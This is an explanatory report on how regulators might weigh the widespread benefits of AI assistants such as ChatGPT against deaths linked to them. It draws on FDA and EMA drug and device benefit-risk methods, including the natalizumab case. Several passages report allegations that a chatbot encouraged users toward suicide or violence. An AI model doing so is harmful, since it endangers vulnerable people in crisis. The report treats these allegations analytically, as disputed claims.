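# Weighing Widespread Benefits Against Identifiable Deaths in Judging General-Purpose AI Assistants

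## What is being compared when a widely used assistant is linked to deaths?

General-purpose AI assistants, of which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known, are chatbots that companies offer for almost any task, from drafting a letter to explaining a blood test. More than a billion people use them, and since 2025 bereaved families have sued the companies over particular deaths. Regulators and developers therefore have to weigh severe harm to some people against benefits to many others. Medical regulators have made such judgements for decades, but usually about products with a stated use and a measured effect. An assistant has neither, and most of its benefits are small, spread across many people and hard to trace to any one of them.

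On 20 January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued publicly about deaths linked to ChatGPT. An account on X called DogeDesigner had posted that ChatGPT "has now been linked to 9 deaths tied to its use", five of them alleged suicides (quoted in International Business Times UK, *ChatGPT Leading to Deaths*). Musk shared the post and added, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." Altman replied within hours that "almost a billion people use it" and that some of them "may be in very fragile mental states" (quoted in NDTV, 2026).

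Nine deaths, a billion users. Both numbers sound as if they ought to settle something.

### Why neither number settles anything

The figure of nine deaths is poorly sourced. According to Gizbot's *‘Don’t Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT’*, the magazine Forbes could not verify it and DogeDesigner gave no source for it. The claim also became stronger when it was repeated. DogeDesigner wrote "linked", but NDTV summarised the post as an allegation that ChatGPT "had caused" nine deaths. These claims are very different, because a reporter can link a death to a chatbot when police found a worrying question in the dead person's chat history, or when a family believes that the chatbot talked their son into it.

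OpenAI denies liability and calls the claims unproven, Rahul M (2026) reported in *‘Don’t Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT’*. The claims in a family's complaint remain allegations until a court has tried them. A judge who lets such a case proceed at an early stage has usually decided only that the claims would support a legal case if true, and a settlement leaves the question of cause unresolved. None of this makes the allegations false, and some of them rest on long chat logs that are distressing to read.

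Even if all nine deaths were real and ChatGPT contributed to each, we would still need to know how many people used it, over how long, and how many deaths occurred among similar people who never did. The figure could also be far too low, because it counts only cases that reached the news, and nobody checks the chat history of most people who die.

Altman's number has a different gap, because it counts users and doesn't measure how much they benefit. More than a billion people use tobacco, so wide use doesn't show that a product is good for people. People's continued use of an assistant is some evidence that they get something out of it, but it doesn't show how much, or whether anyone is healthier, richer or less alone as a result. Altman did say what the benefit should be weighed against. TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* (2026) reports him saying that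 OpenAI had to protect vulnerable users while keeping guardrails that "still allow all of our users to benefit from our tools", but he didn't say how large that benefit was.

Altman responded in kind, writing that "apparently more than 50 people have died" in crashes related to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, a remark also reported in The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide*. He too gave a death count without a denominator, though miles driven would be a decent one. Musk has defended Autopilot as a safety improvement, which is a claim about how many people would have died without it, but his post about ChatGPT made no such comparison. In a deposition for his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk also testified that "nobody has committed suicide because of Grok", xAI's own chatbot, while people apparently had because of ChatGPT. The claim, quoted in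 The Hans India's *Musk Accuses OpenAI of Safety Lapses, Says Grok Has ‘Cleaner Track Record’*, came with no user numbers for either product. If two chatbots were equally dangerous and one had a tenth of the users, it would have about a tenth of the deaths, and quite possibly none that anybody had noticed.

### How many people use assistants, and for what

Altman's "almost a billion" was about right at the time. OpenAI reached 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and later announced more than a billion active users, according to CTV News. By 29 September, the company was referring to its "collective 1.2B weekly users" (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Adding these figures together would be misleading because many people use both products, and a monthly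 count includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses.

Weekly user counts are also poor measures of exposure. A state forensic psychologist in Maine testified that a man who killed his wife in February 2025 had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day. A weekly count would include him once, the same as someone who asked for one recipe. If harm comes mainly from very long, intimate conversations, the relevant denominator is the number of people who have them, which is much smaller than a billion.

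Companion apps such as Replika offer a simulated friend or partner, and tools such as Woebot were built for mental health. People also use general-purpose assistants for companionship and mental health support, though they weren't designed for either. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) say that up to one in eight US adolescents turn to general-purpose or companion chatbots for such support. They call this use "off-label", a medical term for prescribing a drug for a purpose its regulator hasn't approved. They think it may bring benefits but note that it hasn't been clinically validated. The same conversations could produce some of the worst harms and some of the largest benefits.

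### Victims nobody can name

We can't reliably tell from a short list of deaths linked to an assistant whether it raises or lowers the number of suicides. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that an assistant has a billion users, and that 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year if it had no effect on anybody. That is 100,000 deaths a year. Many of those people will have used the assistant in their last weeks, and some will have talked to it about dying. If the assistant raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be 1,000 more or 1,000 fewer deaths a year. In all three cases, a journalist could probably find nine families with a harrowing chat log, and the resulting lists would look much the same.

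An *identified victim* is a particular person known to have been harmed or to be in danger, such as a teenager whose parents name him in a lawsuit. A *statistical victim* is someone who, according to population figures, has been or will be harmed, but whom nobody can single out. The 1,000 extra deaths in the second world are statistical because no investigator could tell which of the 101,000 suicides they were. The economist Thomas Schelling made the contrast famous in 1968, and psychologists have since tested whether people care more about identified victims.

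*Attribution* means working out how much of an outcome the assistant caused. For one death, the question might be whether a man who had felt suicidal for years would have died that month without it. For a population, it might be whether the assistant raised the number of suicides from 100,000 to 101,000. Answering one question may not answer the other. A researcher with good enough data might show that an assistant raises the suicide rate without being able to attribute any single death to it. A court might find that it caused one death while the overall rate was falling.

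How large a risk seems also depends on how it is expressed. *Absolute risk* is the chance itself, here 10 in 100,000 a year. *Relative risk* is one chance divided by another, here 10.1 over 10, or 1.01. The harmful assistant therefore raises a user's relative risk by 1% and their absolute risk by one in a million. Suppose the assistant also doubles a much rarer harm that strikes one person in 10 million each year. The relative risk is 2, which would make an alarming headline, but this adds only 100 cases a year among the billion users, while the barely visible 1% rise in the common harm adds 1,000.

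An average over a billion people can also mislead, by understating the risk to some of them. Suppose that all 1,000 extra deaths fall among one million users who are already in crisis. Their added risk is then one in a thousand, and everyone else's is zero. A parent whose child is in that group has good reason to ignore the average. Musk addressed his advice to people thinking about a particular person, and a reply about the total number of users doesn't address their concern.

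### Compared with what?

A *comparator* is what people would use or do if the product were absent or different. For someone awake at three in the morning with suicidal thoughts, it might be a helpline, a friend, a search engine, an internet forum or nothing at all. How dangerous the assistant looks depends heavily on which of these it is compared with. Saltz and Leibowicz describe mental health care as often costly, stigmatised or unavailable for lack of providers, and they report that some people avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary psychiatric hold. They add that an assistant that breaks off a conversation with someone in crisis may do harm by abandoning them. If so, ending the conversation can't be treated as a safe baseline. But the alternative to the assistant may not be nothing, since a person absorbed in a chatbot may be talking to it *instead of* to a sister or a doctor.

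Musk and Altman were partly making different comparisons. Musk's "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT" compares using the product with not using it. Altman's complaint, that Musk had sometimes called ChatGPT too restrictive and was now calling it too relaxed, compares one version of ChatGPT with a slightly different one. This is an *incremental comparison*. The typical example is an added safeguard, where a developer asks how many deaths it would prevent and how many ordinary conversations it would spoil. An assistant might do far more good than harm overall and still lack a safeguard that would have saved lives while spoiling few conversations. Its total benefit wouldn't justify leaving that safeguard out. Regulators need the first comparison when deciding whether to ban a product, but much of the time they need the incremental one, as developers do when deciding what to change next.

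### Benefits and harms can each be identified or diffuse

Both the benefits and the harms of an assistant can be diffuse or fall on identifiable people, so the comparison involves more than identified deaths and *diffuse benefits*. Diffuse benefits are gains spread over many people, usually small for each and hard to trace to their cause, such as ten minutes saved on a tax form.

| | Identified | Diffuse |
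|---|---|---|
| Benefit | A user who says that a chatbot stopped them from taking their own life | Ten minutes saved on a form, for millions of people |
| Harm | A teenager whose parents blame a chatbot for his death | A slight rise in a common harm, such as loneliness, across all users |

The user who credits a chatbot with their survival is the counterpart of the teenager in the lawsuit, and developers have good reason to publicise such users, just as plaintiffs' lawyers have to look for victims. Attribution is harder for the survivor, though, because the teenager's death did happen and the parties dispute its cause, while the survivor might have lived without the chatbot. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years.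 So if a hundred high-risk users sincerely say that an assistant kept them alive, most of them would probably have lived through those years anyway, unless they were in much greater danger than the high-risk group as a whole. Some may well owe their lives to it, but nobody can tell which ones.

Diffuse harm is the easiest of the four to overlook, because people don't sue over becoming one percent lonelier and companies don't announce it. Yet by the arithmetic above, a tiny rise in a common harm can outweigh a large rise in a rare one. A comparison that omits diffuse harm could therefore wrongly condemn a product for a few vivid deaths when it is otherwise harmless, or wrongly clear it because the deaths are few.

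### Putting unlike things on one scale

Health economists have two standard ways to convert time saved, loneliness and death into a common unit. The *QALY*, or quality-adjusted life year, combines length of life with its quality. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in worse health counts as a fraction, so raising someone from 0.7 to 0.8 for ten years yields one QALY. If an assistant gave a million people 0.001 of a QALY each, or about nine hours of full health, the total would be 1,000 QALYs. A young person who dies with 50 healthy years ahead loses 50 QALYs, so by this measure the million small gains equal 20 such deaths.

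Many people will object to that last step. Whether it is legitimate to add up small gains until they outweigh a death is an ethical dispute that no unit of measurement can resolve. The 0.001 was also invented, and until someone measures the real figure, a developer can get a favourable result by choosing a slightly larger one.

The *value per statistical life* is the total amount a group would pay to prevent one expected death among its members. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their own risk of death by one in 100,000, the value for that group is $10 million. Regulators can use such a figure to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. It reflects what people would pay for a very small reduction in risk before anyone knows whose life it will save. It is not the price of a particular person's life, and most of the group would presumably pay much more than $100 if their own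 child were in danger.

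## How do drug regulators decide that benefits outweigh deaths?

American law requires a new drug to be "safe". Because almost every drug harms somebody, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, takes this to mean that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), FDA's guidance for drug companies, explains how FDA staff make that judgement, including for drugs that can kill.

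The FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the condition, patients and dose on its label, whereas a general-purpose AI assistant has no such label. The drug's maker must also provide substantial evidence that the drug works, and patients' enthusiasm can't replace that evidence. Officials therefore have a measured benefit to weigh deaths against.

Regulators also weigh a drug's benefits and harms for the intended patients as a group. The FDA would refuse a drug that it expected to do more harm than good across the group, even if some patients badly wanted it. Refusal is most likely when the typical patient would gain little and nobody could tell in advance who would gain a lot. If doctors can identify the patients who would benefit most or face the least risk, the FDA may approve the drug for them alone.

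### The FDA's Benefit-Risk Framework

In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, urged the FDA to develop a systematic way of comparing risks and benefits. The FDA responded with its Benefit-Risk Framework, which has been part of its drug reviewers' templates since 2015. The framework is a table that can be used for any drug, with one column for "Evidence and Uncertainties" and another for "Conclusions and Reasons". Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026), in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences*, explain that the first column is for scientific facts and the second for judgements that involve values. A reader who disagrees with a decision can then see whether they disagree about the drug's effects or about how much those effects matter.

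The first row, Analysis of Condition, covers how serious the illness is, how it progresses and what patients find hardest about it. The second, Current Treatment Options, covers how well existing treatments meet patients' needs, including off-label drugs and treatments that aren't drugs. This row provides the baseline for judging a new drug. When the FDA considered the first over-the-counter contraceptive pill in 2023, flawed study data left it unsure how reliably people would take the pill. To get a realistic standard for comparison, its analysts estimated how often the methods participants had used before the study failed, counting those who had used nothing.

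The seriousness of a condition and the availability of other treatments can change a regulator's decision about the same risk. In 2020, after reports of psychiatric side effects from montelukast, an asthma and hay fever drug that many children take, the FDA added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind a label can carry. It also narrowed the drug's approved use for hay fever, which is less serious than asthma and has more alternative treatments.

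In the Benefit row, reviewers record how large the effect was, how sure they are of it, how long it lasted and whether the trial measured something patients care about. They also look at how the benefit varied among patients, because the average can be modest even if a few patients survived for years. The Risk and Risk Management row covers how severe, frequent and reversible each harm is, how certain reviewers are that the drug caused it, and whether doctors could predict or prevent it. It also covers what the FDA could do about the harm, from adding a line to the label to restricting who may prescribe the drug. For opioid painkillers, the FDA includes among the risks misuse and overdose by people who never had a prescription.

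Regulators write their overall judgement in prose in the last box. They don't add the table's rows up to a total, and they follow no set rule for getting from the rows to the judgement.

RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on considerations for evaluating drug’s benefits and risks* describes the changes from the 2021 draft guidance to the final version as minor. The most informative addition is a list of circumstances that can support approval despite a serious risk. The drug might have a direct and meaningful effect on the most important outcomes of a life-threatening disease, or help people whom existing drugs don't. The other four examples are ways to reduce the harm by changing who takes the drug or how they take it: adding measures that reduce the risk, restricting the drug to a subgroup, lowering the dose, or relying on patients to notice early that the drug isn't helping and stop taking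 it.

The framework's influence on decisions is harder to establish. BioCentury, a trade publication, examined 70 approvals from before October 2017 and found that the FDA's offices used the framework differently. The FDA can also return to the framework after approval, when rare harms that no trial was large enough to detect begin to appear. The agency can then change the label, demand more studies or, rarely, withdraw the drug. Eggers, who helped to create the framework, and colleagues see room to use it more at that stage. This gap matters because reports of deaths accumulate mainly after approval.

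### Three cases, then thirty-one

The case of natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, illustrates these judgements with numbers. The drug treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. Most patients have relapses, from which they recover partly or fully, and many become more disabled over time. Natalizumab reduces both by keeping certain white blood cells out of the brain. But those cells also protect the brain from the JC virus, which is common and normally harmless. When this protection fails, the virus can cause *progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (PML), a brain infection that leaves people severely disabled or kills them.

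The FDA approved natalizumab in 2004, and its makers suspended sales in 2005 after a few patients developed PML, a brain infection. *Natalizumab Wave 2 Case Study Report* (Nixon, Waddingham and colleagues, 2013) describes three cases. Two were multiple sclerosis patients who had also been taking interferon, one of whom died. The third, a patient with Crohn's disease, also died, and doctors at first attributed the death to a brain tumour. Patients wanted the drug back, and in 2006 the FDA let it return under a restricted programme. The European Medicines Agency recommended it the same year for people with highly active multiple sclerosis.

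Doctors worldwide confirmed 23 more cases between July 2008 and October 2009, including four deaths. The total had reached 31 by January 2010, when the EMA finished a review. The agency concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks for patients with highly active disease, who had few other options, and kept the drug on sale with stronger warnings.

Natalizumab came off the market after three cases but stayed on it after 31, because regulators by then knew more about the risk. In 2005 nobody knew whether the three cases were the first of dozens or of thousands. By 2010 regulators knew how many patients had taken the drug, and could estimate the risk at about one case for every 1,000 patients treated for two years or more.

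### Europe's eight steps and the effects table

The EMA began a three-year project on benefit-risk methods in 2009. *Vaccine Liability in the Light of Covid-19*, a legal article, describes the resulting two-level approach, which uses structured description for most drugs and a numerical model for difficult or contentious ones, especially where the balance is close. The project favoured PrOACT-URL for the description, a general decision-making checklist named after the initials of its eight steps. PROTECT, a research partnership of regulators, universities and drug companies coordinated by the EMA, later tried the checklist on natalizumab. The table is based on IMI PROTECT's *PrOACT-URL Framework*.

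| Step | Question | Answer for natalizumab |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | What does the regulator have to decide? | Whether to keep the drug on sale after the PML cases |
| Objectives | Which effects matter? | Fewer relapses and slower disability, against PML and several lesser harms |
| Alternatives | What are the options? | Natalizumab, two older drugs or a placebo |
| Consequences | How does each option perform on each effect? | Figures from regulators' reports and published studies |
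| Trade-offs | How much of one effect is worth how much of another? | Weights from patient representatives |
| Uncertainty | Would different data or weights change the answer? | Vary them and recalculate |
| Risk tolerance | How much risk will the decision-maker accept? | Left out of the exercise |
| Linked decisions | Does the choice fit with past ones, and what precedent does it set? | Left out of the exercise |

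PROTECT could skip the last two steps because it was testing methods, but a regulator has to complete them. The maker of the next drug will ask why its drug isn't also allowed to cause one PML case per 1,000 patients.

The answers to the fourth step go into an *effects table*, which lists each important benefit and harm with its size, unit and uncertainty. The figures in the table below are from *Benefit-Risk Wave 1 case study report* (Nixon, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013), except the PML range, which is from the later report. The table gives the number of patients per 1,000 who experience each event over two years, and leaves out outcomes with no measured difference.

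| Effect | Natalizumab | Placebo | Difference | Uncertainty (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one relapse | 280 | 540 | 260 fewer | 195 to 326 fewer |
| Worsening disability | 110 | 230 | 120 fewer | Not calculated |
| PML | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 more | 1.3 to 1.8 more |
| Raised liver enzymes | 50 | 40 | 10 more | 16 fewer to 38 more |
| Serious herpes infection | 80 | 70 | 10 more | 26 fewer to 45 more |
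| Infusion reaction | 236 | 180 | 56 more | 6 to 114 more |
| Hypersensitivity reaction | 90 | 40 | 50 more | 20 to 82 more |

A table like this already makes some bad arguments difficult. Nobody who reads it can cite the PML cases without seeing the 120 people who avoided worsening disability, or the other way round. But it has a bias that is easy to miss. The trials lasted two years, and the risk of PML rises sharply after two years, so the table understates the harm to anyone who stays on the drug. The time horizon was the hardest issue the researchers had to deal with, according to IMI PROTECT's *What are the lessons learned?*

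### Patients treated for each one helped or harmed

The *number needed to treat* is how many patients must take a drug for one of them to avoid a bad outcome. The *number needed to harm* is how many must take it for one extra patient to suffer a side effect. Each is one divided by a difference in risk:

Number needed to treat = 1 ÷ (risk of the bad outcome without the drug − risk with it)

Number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk of the side effect with the drug − risk without it)

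For worsening disability, the first formula gives 1 ÷ (0.23 − 0.11), or about 8. For PML, the second gives 1 ÷ 0.0015, or about 667. If doctors treat 667 patients for two years, they should expect to cause one case of PML, prevent worsening disability in about 80 patients, and prevent any relapse in about 170.

This states the trade clearly, but we still need a way to decide whether to accept it. The usual rule is that benefit outweighs harm if the number needed to treat is smaller than the number needed to harm, which only makes sense if the two events are equally bad. PML is obviously worse than worsening disability. One remedy is to divide the number needed to harm by how many times worse the harm is. If a case of PML is ten times as bad, 667 becomes 67, which is still far above the number needed to treat, 8. The result now depends on how the weight of ten is chosen.

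### Adding up weights and scores

*Multi-criteria decision analysis* makes such judgements for every outcome at once. It uses one formula:

Total value of an option = sum, over all outcomes, of (weight of the outcome × the option's score on it)

The score measures how well an option does on one outcome, from 0 for the worst level considered to 1 for the best. The weight is how much that outcome matters compared with the others. Nixon (2013), in *IMI PROTECT Case Study*, compares the method to the heptathlon, in which officials convert metres and seconds into points so that they can add up results from a javelin throw and a 200-metre race. Patients on natalizumab averaged 0.47 relapses over two years, and those on placebo averaged 1.46. On a scale from two relapses (score 0) to none (score 1), natalizumab scores 0.77 and placebo 0.27. Relapse has a weight of 8%, so it adds about 0.06 to natalizumab's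 total and 0.02 to placebo's.

These scales are linear, so the hundredth case of PML counts exactly as much as the first. This is convenient, but it is also a moral assumption. Nixon and colleagues mention that regulators who think some rates of harm are unacceptable could instead give the drug a score of zero on that outcome once the rate passes a threshold.

Weights usually come from *swing weighting*. *The application of multi-criteria decision analysis*, a literature review, reports that 18 of 22 benefit-risk studies used it. Respondents imagine a treatment that performs as badly as possible on every outcome, then choose the outcome they would most like to swing from worst to best. That outcome gets 100 points, and the others get fewer, depending on how much their swings matter relative to the first. When there are many outcomes, respondents first compare them within small groups, such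 as infections, and then compare the top outcome from each group. The analyst then rescales the points to add up to 100%.

The swing matters because we can't say how important relapses are until we know how many there are. When PROTECT's researchers stretched the relapse scale from one relapse to two, they had to double its weight. The way people are asked also affects the result. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* summarises a study of 25 Russian healthcare decision-makers in which the ranking of criteria depended on whether people rated each one separately or used swing weights.

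PROTECT's weights for natalizumab came from two people, both members of a European multiple sclerosis organisation. The researchers asked them to judge as a regulator would on patients' behalf, but they felt unable to do that and gave their own values. As a check, the researchers asked how many patients would have to avoid a worsening of disability to make up for one case of PML. Under the agreed weights, the answer was ten.

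With these weights, PML accounts for 55.9% of the total, worsening disability for 5.6% and any relapse for 3.9%. Multiplying each difference in the effects table by its weight gives natalizumab 1.01 points over placebo for relapses and 0.67 for disability. It loses 0.39 points for the lesser harms and only 0.08 for PML. Nixon and colleagues got a net result of +1.21, in favour of the drug.

PML has by far the largest weight, but it is so rare that it barely affects the result. It lowers natalizumab's score less than raised liver enzymes, a warning sign in a blood test, which ought to make us suspicious. The two representatives had given raised liver enzymes twice the weight of worsening disability. IMI PROTECT acknowledges that the team questioned some of the weights, and that people struggle to grasp very large numbers. A lower weight for liver enzymes would make natalizumab look even better,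 so these doubts don't support the case against the drug, but they are a reason not to rely on the result's second decimal place.

### How far the weights have to move

After subtracting the lesser harms, natalizumab's benefits are worth as much as preventing about 150 worsenings of disability for each case of PML. Anyone weighing the two should therefore want the drug on the market unless they think one case of PML is more than about 150 times as bad as one worsening.

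IMI PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)* estimates the weight implied by the 2005 suspension of natalizumab by comparing the rate of PML at the time with the worsenings of disability that the drug prevented. At that weight, one case of PML counts as much as 60 worsenings, about six times the weight the patient representatives gave it. The balance stayed positive even when the researchers used that weight and also doubled the rate of PML. The figure of 60 probably isn't anyone's considered view of PML, because the calculation treats the suspension as a judgment about a known risk. It can be sensible to stop sales while finding out how large a risk is, even if the drug will probably return to the market.

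The break-even rate of PML also depends on how an analyst counts relapses. The sum above counts patients who had any relapse, and by that count about 23 in every 1,000 would have to develop PML before the harms equalled the benefits. When Nixon counted every relapse, including second and third ones, the figure rose to 64. Both figures are far above the observed 1.5, so the choice doesn't change the conclusion here, but it could in a closer case.

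The FDA had a closer case in 2019, when it considered ticagrelor, an anti-clotting drug, for preventing first heart attacks and strokes. By a simple count, the drug seemed to cause more serious harms, mainly major bleeds, than it prevented. FDA analysts then asked the reviewers to weight each outcome by its clinical importance and ran a multi-criteria analysis. Eggers and colleagues report that this led the reviewers to re-examine some key uncertainties and supported a more confident decision to approve. That decision may well have been right, since a bleed and a stroke needn't be equally bad. But the reviewers chose the weights themselves after the trial results were known, and FDA guidance recommends specifying such analyses in advance to reduce bias.

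### A blood test divides the average

PML is caused by the JC virus, so a patient who has never caught the virus should be at very little risk. A blood test can detect antibodies to the virus, and in 2011 natalizumab's label began to list them as a risk factor. Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012), in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, estimated the risk at no more than 0.09 cases per 1,000 among patients without antibodies. They estimated it at 11.1 per 1,000 among patients who had antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and were in their third or fourth year of treatment. The average of 1.5 per 1,000 had combined patients whose risks differed more than a hundredfold.

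For patients without antibodies, the benefits are equivalent to avoiding over 2,500 worsenings of disability per case of PML, and hardly anyone would weigh PML heavily enough to reject the drug. For those at highest risk, the figure is about 21. At the representatives' weight of 10, the benefits still outweigh the risk, but at a weight of 60 they clearly don't. This comparison is rough because it sets benefits from the first two years against risks from the third and fourth. Even so, the disagreement over how heavily to weigh PML, which made no difference for the average patient, determines whether treatment is justified for patients at highest risk.

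The test also changed who makes the decision. The regulator no longer had to find one answer for everybody, and a patient with antibodies could discuss with a neurologist whether to start, stop or switch. *A decade of natalizumab and PML* describes this less favourably as a large transfer of risk to doctors and patients without open review or discussion. Both descriptions seem fair. A patient who knows her own risk can make a better choice than a regulator who knows only the average, but regulators can use warnings to avoid deciding how much risk is too much.

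### Should regulators put numbers on it?

Large drug companies have pressed the FDA for over a decade to adopt a quantitative method, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Benefit/Risk Framework Gets High Marks But Could Be Improved* and related coverage. They argue, in part, that when the FDA explains a decision in prose, readers can't see the step that settled it. Sun, Heske and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Regulatory Product Approvals*, complain that the FDA's benefit-risk framework lists the important factors without clearly giving the reason for approval. They propose a single net-benefit score and tried it on 185 products. A score that predicted past approvals would show that the FDA had been consistent, but its decisions could still have been wrong.

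Description alone can also leave people unable to decide. IMI PROTECT's *What are the key messages?* describes another PROTECT exercise, on the psoriasis drug efalizumab, in which participants worked through two descriptive frameworks and judged after each that they still couldn't justify a decision.

The FDA says that the assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment" and that a description in words is enough in many cases. A quantitative model adds little when a drug has large benefits and no serious risks, and it can't supply the missing data when a trial failed to measure an important harm. For complex trade-offs, the agency accepts quantitative analysis to inform its decision, but never to determine it. The EMA takes a similar position and doesn't require companies to submit such models.

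Another reason was that reviewers had to be confident that decision analysis wouldn't take away their autonomy, according to Eggers and colleagues. *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products* reports that the biggest hurdle for employees at one drug company was putting numbers on the importance of benefits and risks, and finds no consensus on the best way to do it.

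These are good reasons not to let a total make the decision, but weaker reasons not to calculate one. A regulator who keeps natalizumab on the market has accepted, at least implicitly, that a case of PML is no worse than about 150 worsenings of disability. Writing that down lets patients and doctors object. The break-even figure is also more useful than the +1.21, because people who disagree about the weights can still agree on it and then check whether their disagreement would change the decision. Regulators of medical devices have tried to get better weights than two people's answers by surveying large numbers of patients.

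The FDA now has less capacity for this kind of work. The Decision Support and Analysis Staff, the small team that ran the ticagrelor analysis, had stopped operating by April 2025, after the agency was reorganised.

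## How do device regulators use patients' own preferences?

The FDA's device centre, which reviews products such as pacemakers and implants, has done more than the agency's drug centre to measure how much risk patients would accept. *Patient Preferences in Regulatory Benefit-Risk Assessments* reports that the drug centre has preferred more qualitative work. The drug centre may be catching up, as it helped to issue a draft guideline in February 2026, FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* (2026). ISPOR's *ICH E22* gives 2027 as the expected date of the final version.

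### What device reviewers consider

The law requires the FDA to weigh a device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. The current guidance, *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), lists what reviewers consider and applies the list to hypothetical cases, including an implant for patients with a severe chronic condition who have tried every other treatment.

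| Factor | What reviewers ask | Answer for the invented implant |
|---|---|---|
| Type and size of benefit | What improves, and by how much? | Large relief of symptoms and better quality of life |
| Probability of benefit | How many patients benefit, and can anyone predict which? | About 75%, and nobody can predict which |
| Duration of benefit | How long does it last? | Unknown after the first year |
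| Severity and probability of harm | What can go wrong, and how often? | 1% die from the surgery, and under 3% have other harmful events |
| Duration of harm | Is it temporary or permanent? | The implant usually stays in for life and may be hard to remove |
| Uncertainty | How reliable is the evidence? | The trial lasted a year, and the surgery itself may explain some of the improvement |
| Alternatives | What else could patients use? | Little or nothing |
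| Patients' tolerance for risk | Would patients accept this trade? | Most would |
| Risk reduction | Can anyone make the device safer to use? | Only specially trained surgeons may implant it |

The FDA would probably approve this implant. Out of every 100 patients, about 75 would benefit substantially and one would die from the surgery. That death rate is more than six times the rate of PML among patients taking natalizumab, and PML isn't always fatal.

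Most of these factors are part of the drug framework too. Device reviewers also have to count harms from the operation, and they can give a lot of weight to engineering tests, which simulate more years of wear than a clinical trial could cover. They may accept more uncertainty about a new technology that meets an unmet need, partly because later versions may be better.

The bigger difference is how much weight regulators can give to a minority of patients who are willing to accept a risk. Drug reviewers weigh benefits and risks for the intended patients as a group, whereas the device centre defines an unreasonable risk as one that "no set of reasonable patients would be willing to endure" for the probable benefit. A device's benefits must still outweigh its risks, but the preferences of patients who are unusually willing to take a risk, and have sensible reasons, can help show that the benefits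 are greater.

The FDA says small benefits may not outweigh a device's risks unless many patients get them, while a large benefit may do so even if few patients get it. Everyone who might benefit from an implant also runs its risks, so each patient can ask whether the possible benefit is worth the risk. The FDA's position is therefore not permission to add up small benefits across many people until they outweigh a death, and its reasoning doesn't carry over to a product that puts a small group at risk and mostly benefits other people.

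The FDA also holds that isolated case reports generally can't show that a device is safe or effective, though they can help identify one whose safety is questionable. By that standard, a list of deaths linked to a chatbot would be a reason to investigate it, but a list of grateful users wouldn't establish a benefit.

### From choices to a maximum acceptable risk

A *discrete-choice experiment* is a survey in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical products. Researchers first pick the attributes that might matter, such as the amount of weight lost, how long the loss lasts and the risk of dying, and give each a few levels. Five attributes with four levels each would make 1,024 possible devices, so researchers usually show people a selection that still lets them separate the effects of the attributes. *Preferences of overweight and obese patients for weight loss programmes* (Mühlbacher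 and Bethge, 2013) used such a selection, called a fractional factorial design, in a survey of 110 patients.

Each question then describes two devices, and the respondent picks one. Device A might reduce a person's weight by 20% with a 5 in 10,000 risk of death, and device B by 10% with no risk of death. The researchers work out from the pattern of choices how much the risk of death matters to respondents, so respondents don't have to put a number on it themselves, which most people would find very hard.

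To do this, they assume that each device has a value to the respondent and that people usually, though not always, pick the device with the higher value. With one benefit and one risk, a simple version of the model is:

Value of a device = (weight of benefit × amount of benefit) − (weight of risk × amount of risk)

Chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

Software then finds the weights that best predict the choices people actually made. The *maximum acceptable risk* is the highest risk of a stated harm that people say they would take for a stated benefit. In the model, it is the point where the added risk exactly cancels the added benefit:

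Maximum acceptable risk = (weight of benefit × added benefit) ÷ weight of risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each percentage point of body weight lost is worth 0.1 and each 1 in 10,000 risk of death is worth −0.2. If device A takes off ten percentage points more than device B, the extra weight loss is worth 1.0, and the maximum acceptable risk is 1.0 ÷ 0.2, or 5 in 10,000.

The term "maximum acceptable risk" is slightly misleading, because the model predicts that people will refuse device A half the time at that level of added risk, 5 in 10,000. It predicts that they will choose the device 65% of the time at 2 in 10,000 and 35% of the time at 8 in 10,000.

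Researchers can also start with a stated risk and find the least benefit that people would want in return. MDIC (2015), a framework from a partnership of regulators, device companies and patient groups, pairs this *minimum acceptable benefit* with the maximum acceptable risk. In the example, people would want at least two extra points of weight loss in return for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death.

Both results hold only within the range that the survey covered. The formula can calculate an acceptable risk for losing 60% of one's body weight, but respondents answered no questions about a loss that large. The FDA generally rejects such extrapolation, according to *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, an account of the 2026 guidance by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

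A multi-criteria analysis can also take its weights from a patient survey instead of from a couple of patient representatives like those in the natalizumab exercise. *Patient-Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments* (Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues, 2018) applied patients' weights to trial results for epilepsy drugs and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the trials alone.

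### The obesity survey and the Maestro implant

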